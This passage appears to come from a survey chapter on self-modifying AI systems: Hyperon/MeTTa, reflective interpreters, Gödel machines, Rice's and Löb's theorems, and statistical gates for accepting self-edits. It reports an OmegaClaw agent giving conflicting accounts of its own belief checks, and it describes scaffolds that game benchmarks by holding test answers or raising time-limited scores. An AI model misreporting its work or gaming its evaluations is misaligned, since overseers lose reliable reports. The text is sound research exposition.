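In tree calculus and SF-calculus, a tag like this has to go inside the program, where a simplifier may delete it. Here the note is a separate expression that contains the rule. When `reprice` removes the rule, a readable copy remains in the note. The interpreter doesn't run that copy because it uses only rules stored as separate entries. The new rule has no recorded author until someone adds a second note. Goertzel also proposes storing a trace of each run in a "history" part of the graph, so that a program could examine how a procedure had behaved.

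The same kind of link can connect a procedure to its test results, its purpose or the facts it uses. Before changing how the store records prices, an editor could search for every rule that reads a price. The search would miss any Python function that does so, because the graph does not contain the code inside a grounded atom. It does not even show how many inputs such a function takes unless the function's author adds a description. `match` is also grounded, and Vandervorst reports that this once caused a fault. A developer's code used a comma to mean a pair, and it stopped working when a new version of `match` gave the comma a special meaning. No query could have found the conflict in advance, because the definition of `match` was not in the graph.

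Several programs can work on one graph at once, but their edits may collide. Suppose one program evaluates `(reprice 3)` while another evaluates `(reprice 4)`, and both find the original rule before either changes it. Adding and removing are separate steps in the published semantics, so both programs may add their new rules, and a pen then costs both 16 and 21. Programs that edit separate copies of a tree avoid this problem, but someone has to merge the copies afterward. A shared graph needs a way to remove one rule and add another in a single step.

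Graphs are also slower to run. An interpreter follows a branch of a tree by moving to the next node, but MeTTa has to search the store for matching rules. In 2021 Goertzel called the efficient interpretation of MeTTa "an unexplored domain". Vandervorst points out that when one query is nested inside another, a simple interpreter runs the inner query again for every result of the outer one.

### The objection from Lisp

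Sceptics object that self-modifying code is old and that neither Lisp nor EURISKO led to general intelligence. They argue that getting a machine to understand code well enough to improve it is much harder than representing code as data.

In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel recalls that he had long thought serious researchers should resist designing a new programming language, because many who did so spent their careers on the language instead of on AI. He defends Hyperon's new language on the grounds that the team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed, whereas the designers of Lisp and Prolog did not start from a set of AI programs they wanted to write.

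That is a reason to expect MeTTa to suit its developers' algorithms, but it does not answer the point about understanding code. A better reply is that types and searchable links help with this by letting a program look up what a procedure depends on before changing it. EURISKO's history gives this some support, because its edits worked best on short pieces of code with labelled purposes. But a graph does not by itself make the effects of small edits more predictable, as Looks and Goertzel wanted an encoding to do. Changing `*` to `+` in the charging rule takes one edit in either a graph or a tree and produces the same wrong price.

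### What the developers have built and measured

The ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released a first alpha version of the Hyperon framework in November 2025. PeTTa, another version of MeTTa, translates MeTTa functions into the logic programming language Prolog. Its designer, Patrick Hammer, writes in *MeTTa language transpiler* that it is on average at least 500 times faster than Hyperon's original interpreter. This is Hammer's own figure, and detailed benchmarks were to follow. The original interpreter lacked most of the usual optimisations, so the comparison does not show how PeTTa performs against ordinary languages.

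Hammer and Peter Isaev use PeTTa for reasoning on mobile robots, with technology based on NARS, a system that draws conclusions from limited and uncertain evidence. *A meta-probabilistic-programming language for bisimulation of probabilistic and non-well-founded type systems* (2022) presents a formal model of MeTTa in which other type systems can be defined, and includes a computer-checked proof for a small type system. Neither project measures whether a system improves by editing its own rules.

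OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with Hyperon, is the most direct attempt at self-modification. According to the guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the agent's main loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, which can be inspected and changed. The language model decides what to do and can pass problems to two reasoning engines, one based on the logic used in NARS and the other on a probabilistic logic. The AtomSpace is one of the agent's three memory layers.

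OmegaClaw already adds rules to its own store in a small way. Each setting, such as the name of a chat channel, begins with an empty definition, and when the agent starts, a rule called `configure` adds a definition with the actual value. Its skills are MeTTa rules too:

```
(= (tavily-search $query)
   (py-call (agentverse.tavily_search $query)))
```

This rule makes the skill visible in the graph, but Python code performs the web search. A program could rewrite the rule to call a different search service, but it would have to edit a Python file as text, as other coding agents do, to change how the search works.

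In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an OmegaClaw agent, Max Botnick, that "reprogrammed itself" after a discussion about honesty. The agent had criticised a mathematical paper on self-deception, arguing that a system whose beliefs are in separate compartments may not notice when they conflict. It proposed regular checks across the compartments. Some days later, Goertzel asked whether it could add such checks to its own code. It replied that it had already built and validated several modules, but they were not running in its main loop. It described the system for scheduling the checks as "validated but dormant".

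The agent had written new code, but the exchange does not show that the code changed its later behavior. The evidence for the original problem is also weak, because the agent's accounts of it conflict. In one message, the agent wrote that five of its seven beliefs about itself were inflated and that only an outside challenge had revealed this, but it later wrote that the challenge had caught two of the seven. Goertzel does not compare the agent's honesty before and after the change.

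Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* proposes a more rigorous test. Experimenters would copy an agent into a sandbox, delete the statement of one of its goals along with some related memories, and measure whether and how fast the goal returns. Each goal would have its own region of the graph and a few repair rules. Those rules can overlap in only finitely many ways, so a program could check that they restore the same goal in whatever order they run. Goertzel presented this work around the AGI-26 conference in 2026, when the experiments were still planned. The Hyperon developers have not yet published a measurement in which an agent performs better because it rewrote its own atoms.

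## Giving a running system access to its own code

The OmegaClaw agent that wrote modules for checking its own honesty, but never ran them, behaved the same as before. Changing the code of ordinary software can also leave its behaviour unchanged. A Python program normally reads its source file once, when it starts. If an agent rewrites the file later, the running program continues with the old version, and the file no longer accurately describes what the program is doing. To change itself while it runs, a system needs a description tied to the procedure it is carrying out.

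### Causal connection

Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, calls a system causally connected to something it represents if a change to either one produces a matching change in the other. Suppose a program steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there. In a reflective system, the thing represented is the system itself.

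A causally connected description of the office agent's sales routine would show that the routine had reached step 3 and what the total was then. If the agent then edited step 3 in the description, the routine would use the new step without a restart.

Debuggers, the tools programmers use to find faults, display the state of a paused program and let the programmer alter it. But they rely on details of the particular machine, and they have to avoid disturbing their own records while they work. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) set out to make a program's ability to inspect and alter itself a regular part of the language.

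A self-interpreter does not give a running system access to its own code. A Lisp program gives the same results when it runs through an interpreter written in Lisp, but the original interpreter still runs underneath, with its own state. The interpreter on top cannot look up a variable that the one underneath has set, and editing the top one affects only the programs that run through it.

Maes points out that the simplest way to guarantee a causal connection between a system and its description is to use the description itself to run the system. The description and the running code then cannot differ, because they are the same text. But that text must be both clear enough to reason about and efficient enough to run, and these aims often conflict.

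### A program that can produce its own text

Before a program can edit itself, it has to get hold of its own text. It cannot simply contain a full copy, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that there is a way around this. Here is a Python program that prints itself:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap at `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. Inside the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single `%`. The program needs only one stored copy of the template because it uses that copy twice, as the pattern and as the text to insert.

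A program can also do something else with its text. This one counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 50, which is its own length.

Kleene's recursion theorem is more general. Let *f* be any computable rule that maps every program text to a program text. Then there is a program *e* that gives the same output as *f*(*e*) on every input. If *f* maps each text *x* to a program that prints *x*, then *e* prints its own text.

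Neither Python program improves itself. The first prints the same text every time it runs. The second computes its own length, but it has no rule that ranks shorter programs higher and no method for finding them. Each program builds a separate copy of its text, so changing that copy would not affect the running program.

The theorem also sets a limit on improvement. Suppose *f* is an automatic editor meant to improve any program. By the theorem, at least one program will produce the same outputs after *f* edits it, although it may run faster or slower.

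### A self-improving program built from the theorem

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, used Kleene's theorem to construct a program that goes through this cycle:

1. It reconstructs its own full text.
2. It simulates that text for at most *T* steps.
3. It evaluates the record of the simulation.
4. It uses the evaluation to modify the text.
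5. It outputs the modified text, which runs next.

Steps 2 to 4 together make up the rule *f*. The theorem guarantees only that some program gives the same outputs as its own modified version. It does not guarantee that the program outputs or runs that version. Zhang and colleagues add that requirement in their definition of a self-improving program.

They also assume that the evaluator and the modifier always finish, and that *T* is finite, since an unlimited simulation might never end. The program must keep a description of its working parts alongside them and update the description after each edit.

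Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the program can reach any other program text in a finite number of edits, and that it can rewrite all its working parts, including the evaluator. But the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries possible texts in order of length, so the result covers harmful programs, such as one that deletes every file, as well as better ones.

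Whether the program improves depends on the evaluator and the modifier, which the designer has to supply. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it meets a given performance target. Limiting the simulation to *T* steps makes evaluation possible, but the evaluator will miss a fault that first appears at step *T* + 1. For example, if *T* covers one working week, it will miss a sales routine that fails in the first holiday week.

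The paper also argues the reverse, that a system able to compute and make any edit to itself must contain a description of itself and a means of expanding it. The argument applies only to systems that receive none of their code from outside. Most practical systems do not meet that condition, because an agent can open its own source files through the operating system. For them, the main design question is what the interpreter makes available at runtime.

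### 3-Lisp and the tower of interpreters

Smith's answer was 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp in which a program can obtain the state of its own interpreter. That state includes the expression the interpreter is working on, the environment (the table of what each name means) and the continuation (the work that remains once the current expression has a value). While an interpreter works out `(f 5)` inside `(+ 11 (f 5))`, the continuation is "add the result to 11, then carry on".

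A 3-Lisp program runs on an interpreter that is also written in 3-Lisp. That interpreter is a program too, so it needs another copy of the interpreter to run it, and so on without end:

```
          ...
level 2   interpreter, runs level 1
level 1   interpreter, runs level 0
level 0   the user's program
```

A user can write a reflective procedure, which the program calls at level 0 but which runs at level 1, as part of the interpreter:

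```
(define three
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '3)))
```

The interpreter passes the procedure `three` the environment as `env` and the continuation as `cont`. In `(+ 11 (three))`, `three` sends 3 to the continuation, which adds it to 11 and gives 14.

A reflective procedure can also ignore the continuation, `cont`. Des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, defines a procedure `quit` that returns the word "done" without using `cont`. If a user types `(+ 2 (quit))`, the addition never happens. The interpreter running the expression stops, and the one above it prints "done". The procedure received a description of the computation and altered what happened next, which is an example of causal connection.

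A computer cannot run infinitely many interpreters, but it does not need to, because every interpreter above the first few levels does the same routine work of running the standard interpreter below it. Des Rivières's implementation therefore runs the user's program directly until the program calls a reflective procedure. It then constructs the state that the next level up would have had if it had been running all along, and continues from there. It returns to the lower level as soon as it can, because each extra level of interpretation typically makes a program slower by orders of magnitude.

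It can be hard to tell when dropping down is safe, because a user's code that has run as part of an interpreter may have left a change there that takes effect only later. Des Rivières compares such a change to a time bomb.

3-Lisp's description of itself also had gaps. It covered the meaning of names and the order of steps in programs that ran without errors, but not how the interpreter handled errors, input and output. A program therefore could not use it to inspect error handling. Des Rivières notes that a different description could include these things, but would produce a different language.

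Reflective procedures could add new constructs to a language, but they could not change how existing ones worked. In *Language Extension via First-class Interpreters* (1992), Simmons, Jefferson and Friedman removed this limit with Refci, a language in which a running program can replace parts of the interpreter. In one demonstration, they changed how the interpreter looked up variables. When a user then added 5 to `foo`, the interpreter reported that it was looking up `foo` and that the value was 30, then returned 35.

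### One interpreter and a stack of saved states

An endless tower of interpreters has no final level that fixes what its programs mean. What a program at level 0 does depends on the interpreter at level 1, which depends on the one at level 2. In an ordinary computer, this chain ends at a processor with fixed behaviour. In 3-Lisp, each interpreter carries out a basic operation such as `+` by having the interpreter above it perform that operation. The tower would be just as consistent if every level treated `+` as subtraction, so nothing inside it determines which operation `+` means.

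In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, objected that if there is always another level to inspect, the rules of the machine as a whole must be "unfounded or circular". Smith had considered the regress harmless, because only a finite number of levels contain anything distinctive. On this view, 3-Lisp is the limit of taller and taller finite towers, each with an ordinary processor at the top. But Smith had not yet worked out the equations that would define the language this way.

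Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, gave a mathematical account that does not rely on reflection to explain reflection. It needs only one interpreter and a stack of saved states, one for each level above the current program. Moving between levels takes two operations:

- **Moving up.** When a program calls a reflective procedure, the interpreter packages the program's current state as data. It then takes the top saved state off the stack and continues from there, with the package as input to the procedure.
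- **Moving down.** When the procedure restarts the program, the interpreter saves its current state on the stack. It then loads the program's state from the package, including any changes the procedure has made.

To the user, a single interpreter with a stack of levels looks the same as a tower. The interpreter creates each level only when the program reaches it, so the stack can supply as many levels as the program needs. The interpreter's rules come from outside the language, so `+` has a definite meaning. Steunebrink calls this arrangement a "reflective bungalow".

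The drawback is that programs can change the saved states but not the interpreter that processes them. De Volder and Steyaert, in *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*, argue that earlier systems had the same limit, even though the image of a tower suggested otherwise. In those systems, users could add to the interpreter to change how it ran their code, but not how its own core ran. An assessor can therefore count the interpreter that processes the saved states as part of the system's protected core.

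### Sleight

Steunebrink used the single-interpreter design in Sleight, a programming system built for experiments with self-modifying code, particularly the Gödel machine. The Gödel machine is a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Sleight translates programs from Scheme, a version of Lisp, and runs them on a virtual machine, a processor simulated in software.

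A running Sleight program can read and change all its variables and its call stack, the record of which procedures are in progress and where each should resume. Sleight stores all code in variables, so the program can also access its complete source code. Several processes can run at once, and each can inspect and modify the others. According to Steunebrink, a process can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine.

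Access also depends on timing. Steunebrink imagines a machine that may change anything about itself, but only at two o'clock each morning. A fault that appeared at nine in the morning would remain for 17 hours. Sleight instead divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer of 2013, this gave it about 50 million opportunities a second to begin an inspection.

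Reasoning about what an inspection finds takes much longer. If a program spends a thousandth of a second studying its own state, Sleight could run about 50,000 more blocks in that time, and the state might change. Sleight therefore pauses the inspected process by default. A program can instead resume the process at once and watch it change, but most automated reasoning methods assume that their data won't change. When a program inspects its own call stack, each inspection also changes the stack.

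Steunebrink thought the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any moment had been solved. The Gödel machine was still under construction, and the interview includes no example of a program using this access to improve its own performance.

### Editing the live process or a copy

A system with this much access can edit its running process or edit a copy that later takes over. Similarly, it can inspect the live process or a snapshot. Steunebrink notes that the two kinds of inspection may give very different results, even when the system is planning the same edit.

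Suppose the office agent's error handler logs each error message, skips the record that caused it and continues. The agent edits the handler to log the customer's name too, but some records have no name, and looking up a missing name causes an error. When one of these records fails, the new handler also fails. That failure calls the handler again, and the agent gets stuck in a loop.

**Consistency.** An edit to the live process may take effect while the handler is running. Suppose the new handler builds a log entry in its first step and saves it in its second. If the old handler has already finished its first step, the new second step will try to save an entry that does not exist. Pausing the process does not help, because the handler will resume halfway through a different procedure. The agent has to wait until the handler is idle, or let calls in progress finish with the old version. A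 copy starts with a complete new handler, but the original keeps working while the agent prepares the copy, so the agent has to update the copy's list of unfinished tasks before the switch.

The agent can test the copy on a faulty record with no name before the copy handles any real work. If the copy gets stuck, the original can shut it down. The test catches only the faults its examples trigger, so one that used only records with names would miss this fault. A live edit leaves no separate version to test, so the fault first appears when a record with no name fails during normal work, perhaps weeks later.

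**Rollback.** Steunebrink warned that after a system modifies its own running software, "there may be no way back". The handler would normally catch a failure and start a repair, but here the handler itself has failed, so something outside the loop must restore the old version, even if the agent has saved it. In Sleight, a second process could do this. If the system modifies a copy instead, the original stays intact and can take over again, as long as the copy can be stopped. Steunebrink points out that this may be technically impossible if the successor is flawed but powerful. Neither method can recall an email that the faulty version has already sent.

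A live edit changes a few lines and keeps the agent's memory, open connections and half-finished reports. Copying the whole program takes extra memory and computing time, and someone has to work out how to transfer the unfinished tasks. The agent could reduce the memory and computing time needed by copying and testing only the handler, but it might then miss faults in how the handler works with the rest of the program.

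There is a strong reason to edit a copy when changing the error handler, because a bad edit disables the code that would normally handle the resulting error. Many language-model agents that rewrite their own code edit copies. For a low-risk change, such as rewording a report, editing the running code may be good enough.

Zhang and colleagues describe a handover that combines features of both methods. The system first stores the new code as inactive data. It then changes the pointer that determines where execution starts, so that the new code runs at the next stage. It overwrites the old code only after that. This would prevent the error handler from running a mixture of old and new steps, but it would not detect the missing-name fault. If the agent waits to overwrite the old handler until the new one has dealt with some real errors, a separate process can restore the old one in the meantime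 by changing the pointer back.

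## Deciding whether to accept a change

Even a system that can restore its old code needs a rule for accepting changes, which can rely on proof or testing. A proof can cover every case, but someone must first describe the system and its surroundings formally. Testing doesn't require that description, but it covers only the cases tried, and chance affects the scores.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design based on proof is the Gödel machine, which Sleight was built to support. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

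The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. They cover these subjects:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
- **Initial program:** the machine's own starting code, including the proof searcher.
- **Environment:** what the designer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs, often as probabilities.
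- **Utility:** the goal, as a number to maximise. Usually this is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, taking the cost of computation into account.

The searcher can change a proof only through six instructions. For example, one adds an axiom and another applies a rule of logic to earlier lines. None of them can add an invalid step, so the machine does not have to check the finished proof separately. The search ends with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

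```
expected utility of switching to the replacement at time t
  >  expected utility of not switching and searching on
```

The time *t* is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If *t* has not passed, the machine hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. The replacement may also change the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the change is better according to the current utility function.

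Suppose the machine would earn 100 points over the rest of its lifetime with no further changes, and 110 with replacement A. It should switch to A only if switching would earn more than continuing to search. If the searcher would soon find a better replacement, B, and waiting for it would earn 130 points, the target theorem for A is false and cannot be proved from true axioms. If B would take so long to find that waiting would earn only 105 points, switching to A is right.

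Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted switch is globally optimal, in the sense that switching has higher utility than waiting for anything the searcher would find later. The comparison also covers later rewrites, because the utility of switching includes everything the replacement goes on to do. The proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. This may be easy when a change takes a moment to make and doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years.

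### What the optimality theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose one axiom states that every customer record contains a name. The machine could then prove that the office agent's new error handler, which looks up the customer's name, never fails. The proof would be valid, but the handler would still fail on the first record without a name. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book, similarly argues that in uncertain environments an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than its statistics, because both depend on assumed prior probabilities.

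Some changes would improve a system even though it cannot prove that they would. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A Gödel machine has to ignore an improvement if the claim that it is useful is one of these statements, even if the machine has unlimited time. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limit.

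The search can also be extremely slow. The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time that depends on a probability fixed in advance. If the right program is ten instructions long, and each instruction is drawn with equal probability from a set of ten, that program gets one ten-billionth of the time. The search then takes on the order of ten billion times as long as running the program alone. Schmidhuber proves that this method has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, however large. The machine can in principle rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the original slow searcher has to find the first proof.

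### What Rice's theorem rules out

A gate is a program that accepts or rejects proposed changes. An ideal gate would always reach a decision and would accept all real improvements and nothing else. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules this out. It applies to properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. A gate can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, but no gate can decide for every program whether it gives the right total for every possible list of sales.

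Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this to self-improvement and construct a change that defeats any given gate. Suppose the task is to output 1 and the current program outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text, so the proposed replacement can do this:

```
run the gate on this program's own text
if the gate accepts, output 0
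if the gate rejects, output 1
```

If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement is no better than the current program, and if the gate rejects it, the replacement is an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Randomness does not help. If a gate gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every proposal, another program could work through all its possible coin tosses and take the majority answer, and that program would be an ideal gate. Hiding the gate's code makes the replacement harder to write, but it still exists.

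Self-improvement is still possible under Rice's theorem, and a gate can still judge particular changes correctly. If its axioms are true, a gate that requires proof never accepts a bad change. But Moser and colleagues show that it also fails to accept infinitely many good ones. If the current program runs forever without answering, the gate has to prove that the program will never answer, and no sound proof system can do this for every such program.

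Another option is to redefine the goal. Schmidhuber points out that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues likewise prove that an automatic gate can find every improvement among a fixed number of proposals by running them all, if "improvement" means a better score within a fixed number of steps. The troublesome replacement now fails because it has to run the gate, which takes more steps than the limit allows.

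A score measured under a time limit can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks but always takes too long, so it scores 0. An edit makes it solve one task quickly and fail another. The score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve falls to 9. After five such edits, each accepted because it raised the score, the program scores 5 and can solve only five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

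### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

A system that replaces itself with another proof-based system faces a further difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because it does not know what they will be. It needs a general argument:

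1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but step 2 is the problem because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any logic at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the logic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

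A system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for individual statements it can already prove. If it could prove this for every statement, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1. Since the successor uses the same logic, the agent cannot prove that everything the successor proves is true either.

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic. Level 0 is ordinary arithmetic. Level 1 adds the axiom that everything provable at level 0 is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, but the tenth successor is at level 0, and there is no lower level for the next one. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this loss of strength the Löbian obstacle.

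They also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a chosen strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". It suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

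According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form statements about its own reasoning. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this by giving up some of the usual assumptions.

A third approach replaces certainty with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from this observation and consider agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that self when given the chance.

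Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan of action in advance. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that includes modifying itself. The agent chooses the plan in a single calculation, so no version of it has to trust another. In a more realistic version, the agent makes each choice separately, and the proof assumes that these choices never work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and they present both proofs as sketches. The results concern when an agent would choose not to modify itself, and they don't provide a rule for accepting improvements. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder remaining problem, in which an agent builds a successor more intelligent than itself.

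### How the best score misleads

Agents built on language models usually test a change before accepting it. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes them as relaxing the Gödel machine's requirement for a proof to "empirical validation", in which they edit their scaffold and keep whichever version scores higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example.

Keeping the highest-scoring variant produces a selection error. Suppose an agent writes 20 variants of its scaffold, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. On 100 tasks, a variant's score typically falls within about five points of 50%, but the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, by luck. An agent that keeps this variant will appear to have improved by nine points, though its chance of solving a task is still 50%.

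The expected best score depends on the number of variants and the number of tasks:

| Equally good variants | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| 20 | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% | 51% |

Luck can also lead an agent to accept a worse version of itself. If the current version solves 50% of tasks and a new one solves 47%, the new one will still score higher on a test of 100 tasks about 31% of the time. An agent that accepts it will use the weaker version to propose the next change.

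Testing the winner on 100 new tasks removes the selection error, so the lucky variant will score about 50% on average. But these held-out tasks stay unbiased only as long as the agent doesn't use them to choose changes. If it rejects the winner, tries the runner-up on the same tasks and continues until something passes, it is selecting for luck again.

A language model's output also varies from one run to the next, so running each variant several times on every task gives a steadier score. But repeated runs don't test whether a variant works on other kinds of task, since a scaffold that contains the answers to the test will pass it every time.

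### Confidence bounds and an error budget

A confidence bound sets how large a lead has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a simple version. Both programs attempt the same *n* randomly chosen tasks, with scores between 0 and 1, and the gate accepts the new one if its average lead exceeds

```
√(2 ln(1/α) / n)
```

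Let α be the largest acceptable chance of accepting a change that is not an improvement. With α at 5%, the new program must beat the old one by more than 24 percentage points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 points on 10,000. About 20,000 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a change that is truly three points better. Other tests need fewer tasks, but confirming a small improvement always takes many.

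When each test has a 5% error limit, the overall risk of accepting a useless change grows with the number of tests. If an agent tests 40 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore set a single error budget for the system's whole life. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt may use 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Rejected attempts also use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

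The rest of their procedure ensures that the evidence applies to the change the system installs. The agent can use development tasks as often as it likes to find a promising candidate. It then freezes the candidate, fixes the rule for the test and draws new evidence. If the candidate passes, the system must install the exact version it tested, which can be confirmed with a digital fingerprint of the file. The test and the record of the budget belong in the protected core.

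In a later revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues ran this procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate led by 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation draws, so the system adopted it and trained new candidates from it. The best of these led by 0.4 points on the development images but was very slightly behind in confirmation, so the system rejected it. A final check on other images put its true lead at about 0.04 points. The two confirmations took about half a minute each, compared with four hours of training, but confirmation would take much longer relative to training for an agent whose test tasks each take an hour.

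### How strict the test should be

Strict tests reject good changes as well as bad ones. Wu and colleagues compared their error budget with a 5% limit on each test in four sets of simulations. The budget reduced the share of runs with any mistaken acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and the final results were worse in all four sets because the system rejected more improvements.

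In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested several gates on agents that edited their own scaffolds for 30 rounds. They used six combinations of a language model and a task set, with 200 tasks for validation. When the agents kept any version with a higher score, 45.6% of the accepted updates did not improve results on separate test tasks. One gate based on Wu and colleagues' method accepted no updates, and another accepted three across all runs. So few acceptances are unsurprising with only 200 tasks, because the simple bound above requires a 17-point lead at that size even before correcting for repeated tries.

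Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted updates that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update. It also makes the test harder to pass when a validation task has appeared in earlier rounds. A language model allocates the error budget among proposals, but the guarantee holds even if the model allocates it poorly. With TRUST, 2.8% of accepted updates failed to improve the agent.

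This large difference in errors had little effect on the final results. Averaged over the six settings, agents gained 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simpler rule of keeping the higher score, which did better in two settings. The simpler rule made up for most of its mistakes by accepting 38% to 60% of the real improvements, while TRUST accepted only 11% to 21%. TRUST's clearer benefit was stability, as its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the simpler rule.

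The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the experiment's settings, it means only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates will make the agent worse by ten points or more. It also depends on a correction for reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size of that correction from the data. A rule that accepts some bad changes and later recovers may be good enough for rewording a sales report, but one bad update to the code that makes payments may do damage that later improvements cannot undo.

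### Fitting the tasks used for selection

Even a real improvement on the selection tasks may not carry over to others. In September 2026, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, borrowed a remedy from machine learning called regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. RRSI lets an AI edit any part of a scaffold but restricts how it does so:

- The number of separate edits allowed in one proposal falls over time. With fewer edits, it is easier to tell which one helped.
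- Before a proposal gets a score, another model reads the edits and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the test.
- RRSI runs the original scaffold repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance. A new version may not fall below the best score so far by more than this amount, so a series of small losses cannot add up.
- A version that uses more computation must gain enough to justify it, and parts of the scaffold that stop helping become candidates for deletion.

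Xia and colleagues edited one scaffold using a set of legal tasks, then ran it unchanged on three new benchmarks of office and professional work. They used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout.

| Scaffold | Score on the selection tasks | Average on new benchmarks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Edited without restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

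Anyone who looked only at the selection tasks would have chosen the wrong scaffold. The unrestricted edits gained three times as much as RRSI on those tasks but almost nothing elsewhere. Xia and colleagues also ran four earlier methods from the same starting point. All four beat RRSI on the selection tasks, but two of them, including Agentic Harness Engineering, scored slightly worse than the original scaffold on the new benchmarks.

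RRSI's largest gain on selection tasks was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same scaffold gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a new benchmark of software bugs to fix. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains on these two benchmarks were 6.0 and 1.8 points. The largest gain on any new benchmark was 4.7 points, on the workplace tasks of JobBench with Claude Opus 4.8. That gain came from a different scaffold than the 14.1-point gain, so comparing the two does not show how much of one improvement carried over.

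Another form of regularisation hides part of a procedure during testing. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes SkillEvoReg, which removes random instructions from a written skill, has the agent attempt a task with the remaining instructions, and uses the result to revise the skill.

When an agent's score rises, an assessor should ask how many versions the agent tried, including the rejected ones, and how well the final version does on tasks that never influenced which versions were kept.

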